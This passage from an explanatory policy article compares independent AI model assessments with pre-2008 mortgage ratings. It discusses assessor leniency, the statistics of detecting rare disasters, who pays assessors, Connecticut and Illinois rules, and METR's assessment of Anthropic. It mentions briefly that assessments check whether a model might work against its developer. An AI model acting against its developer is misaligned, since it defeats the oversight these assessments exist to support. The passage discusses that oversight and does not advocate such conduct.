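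An AI assessor's accuracy is also much harder to measure than a rating agency's. Researchers could eventually compare mortgage ratings with defaults on thousands of securities, whereas AI disasters are rare and companies keep replacing their models. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a disaster at 1% per model when it is really 5%. There would still be a 60% chance that ten models in a row caused no disaster, and the assessor would then look right. Ruling out a 5% risk with 95% confidence would take 59 models without a disaster. Leading companies each release a model about every two months, so one company would need almost ten years to release that many.

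An assessor's reputation is therefore a weak safeguard against leniency. A second team with the same access could repeat some assessments, and Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the common fund for this. The assessors' lack of a track record might at least make customers cautious. Mortgage ratings, by contrast, had a good record until 2007, which helped persuade investors to rely on them.

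The third difference makes AI assessments less dangerous than the ratings were. A AAA rating lowered the amount of capital a bank had to hold. AI customers get no comparable benefit from an assessment, so they have little reason to want an approval they don't believe. An assessment may find that a model is unlikely to work against its developer, but customers mainly need to know whether it will do a 100-hour job correctly, and most assessments don't cover that.

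Governments could still create such a reward. In Connecticut, a company whose system passes an IVO's assessment can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case, which gives the company a reason to look for a lenient IVO. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. An official who has to buy an audited system may see no need to investigate further.

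Paying assessors independently can't make up for poor methods. An independently paid agency could still have made S&P's mistake about correlation, though it would have had less reason to leave it uncorrected. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to know whether test results indicate much about a model's behaviour in other settings. Kalkar and colleagues would require IVOs to admit when no reliable method exists for answering a question.

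### The case for company payment

AI companies profit from their models and know the most about the risks, so charging them for assessments seems fairer than charging taxpayers. The companies also have far more money than the nonprofits that do much of the assessment work. Kalkar and colleagues accept this argument and object only to letting a company choose its own assessor.

That choice also has advantages. Anthropic gave METR its access before any American law required an audit, and a company may show more to people it trusts. Companies also hire security experts to break into their systems, because they would rather pay to learn of a weakness than have a criminal find it first. Brundage and colleagues note that these tests can find critical flaws that even highly qualified in-house teams miss. An AI company has a similar reason to look for faults that would drive away customers, but it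 has less reason to want an assessor who finds a danger to outsiders or whose report could delay a profitable release.

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. A company that releases a model every two months would launch six or seven more between December 2026 and the start of the audits. For these models, the public will depend mostly on assessments that the companies have agreed to. METR has said that its Anthropic report will describe the scope of its work, the access it had and any other limitations, which would at least let readers judge how much Anthropic allowed METR to see.
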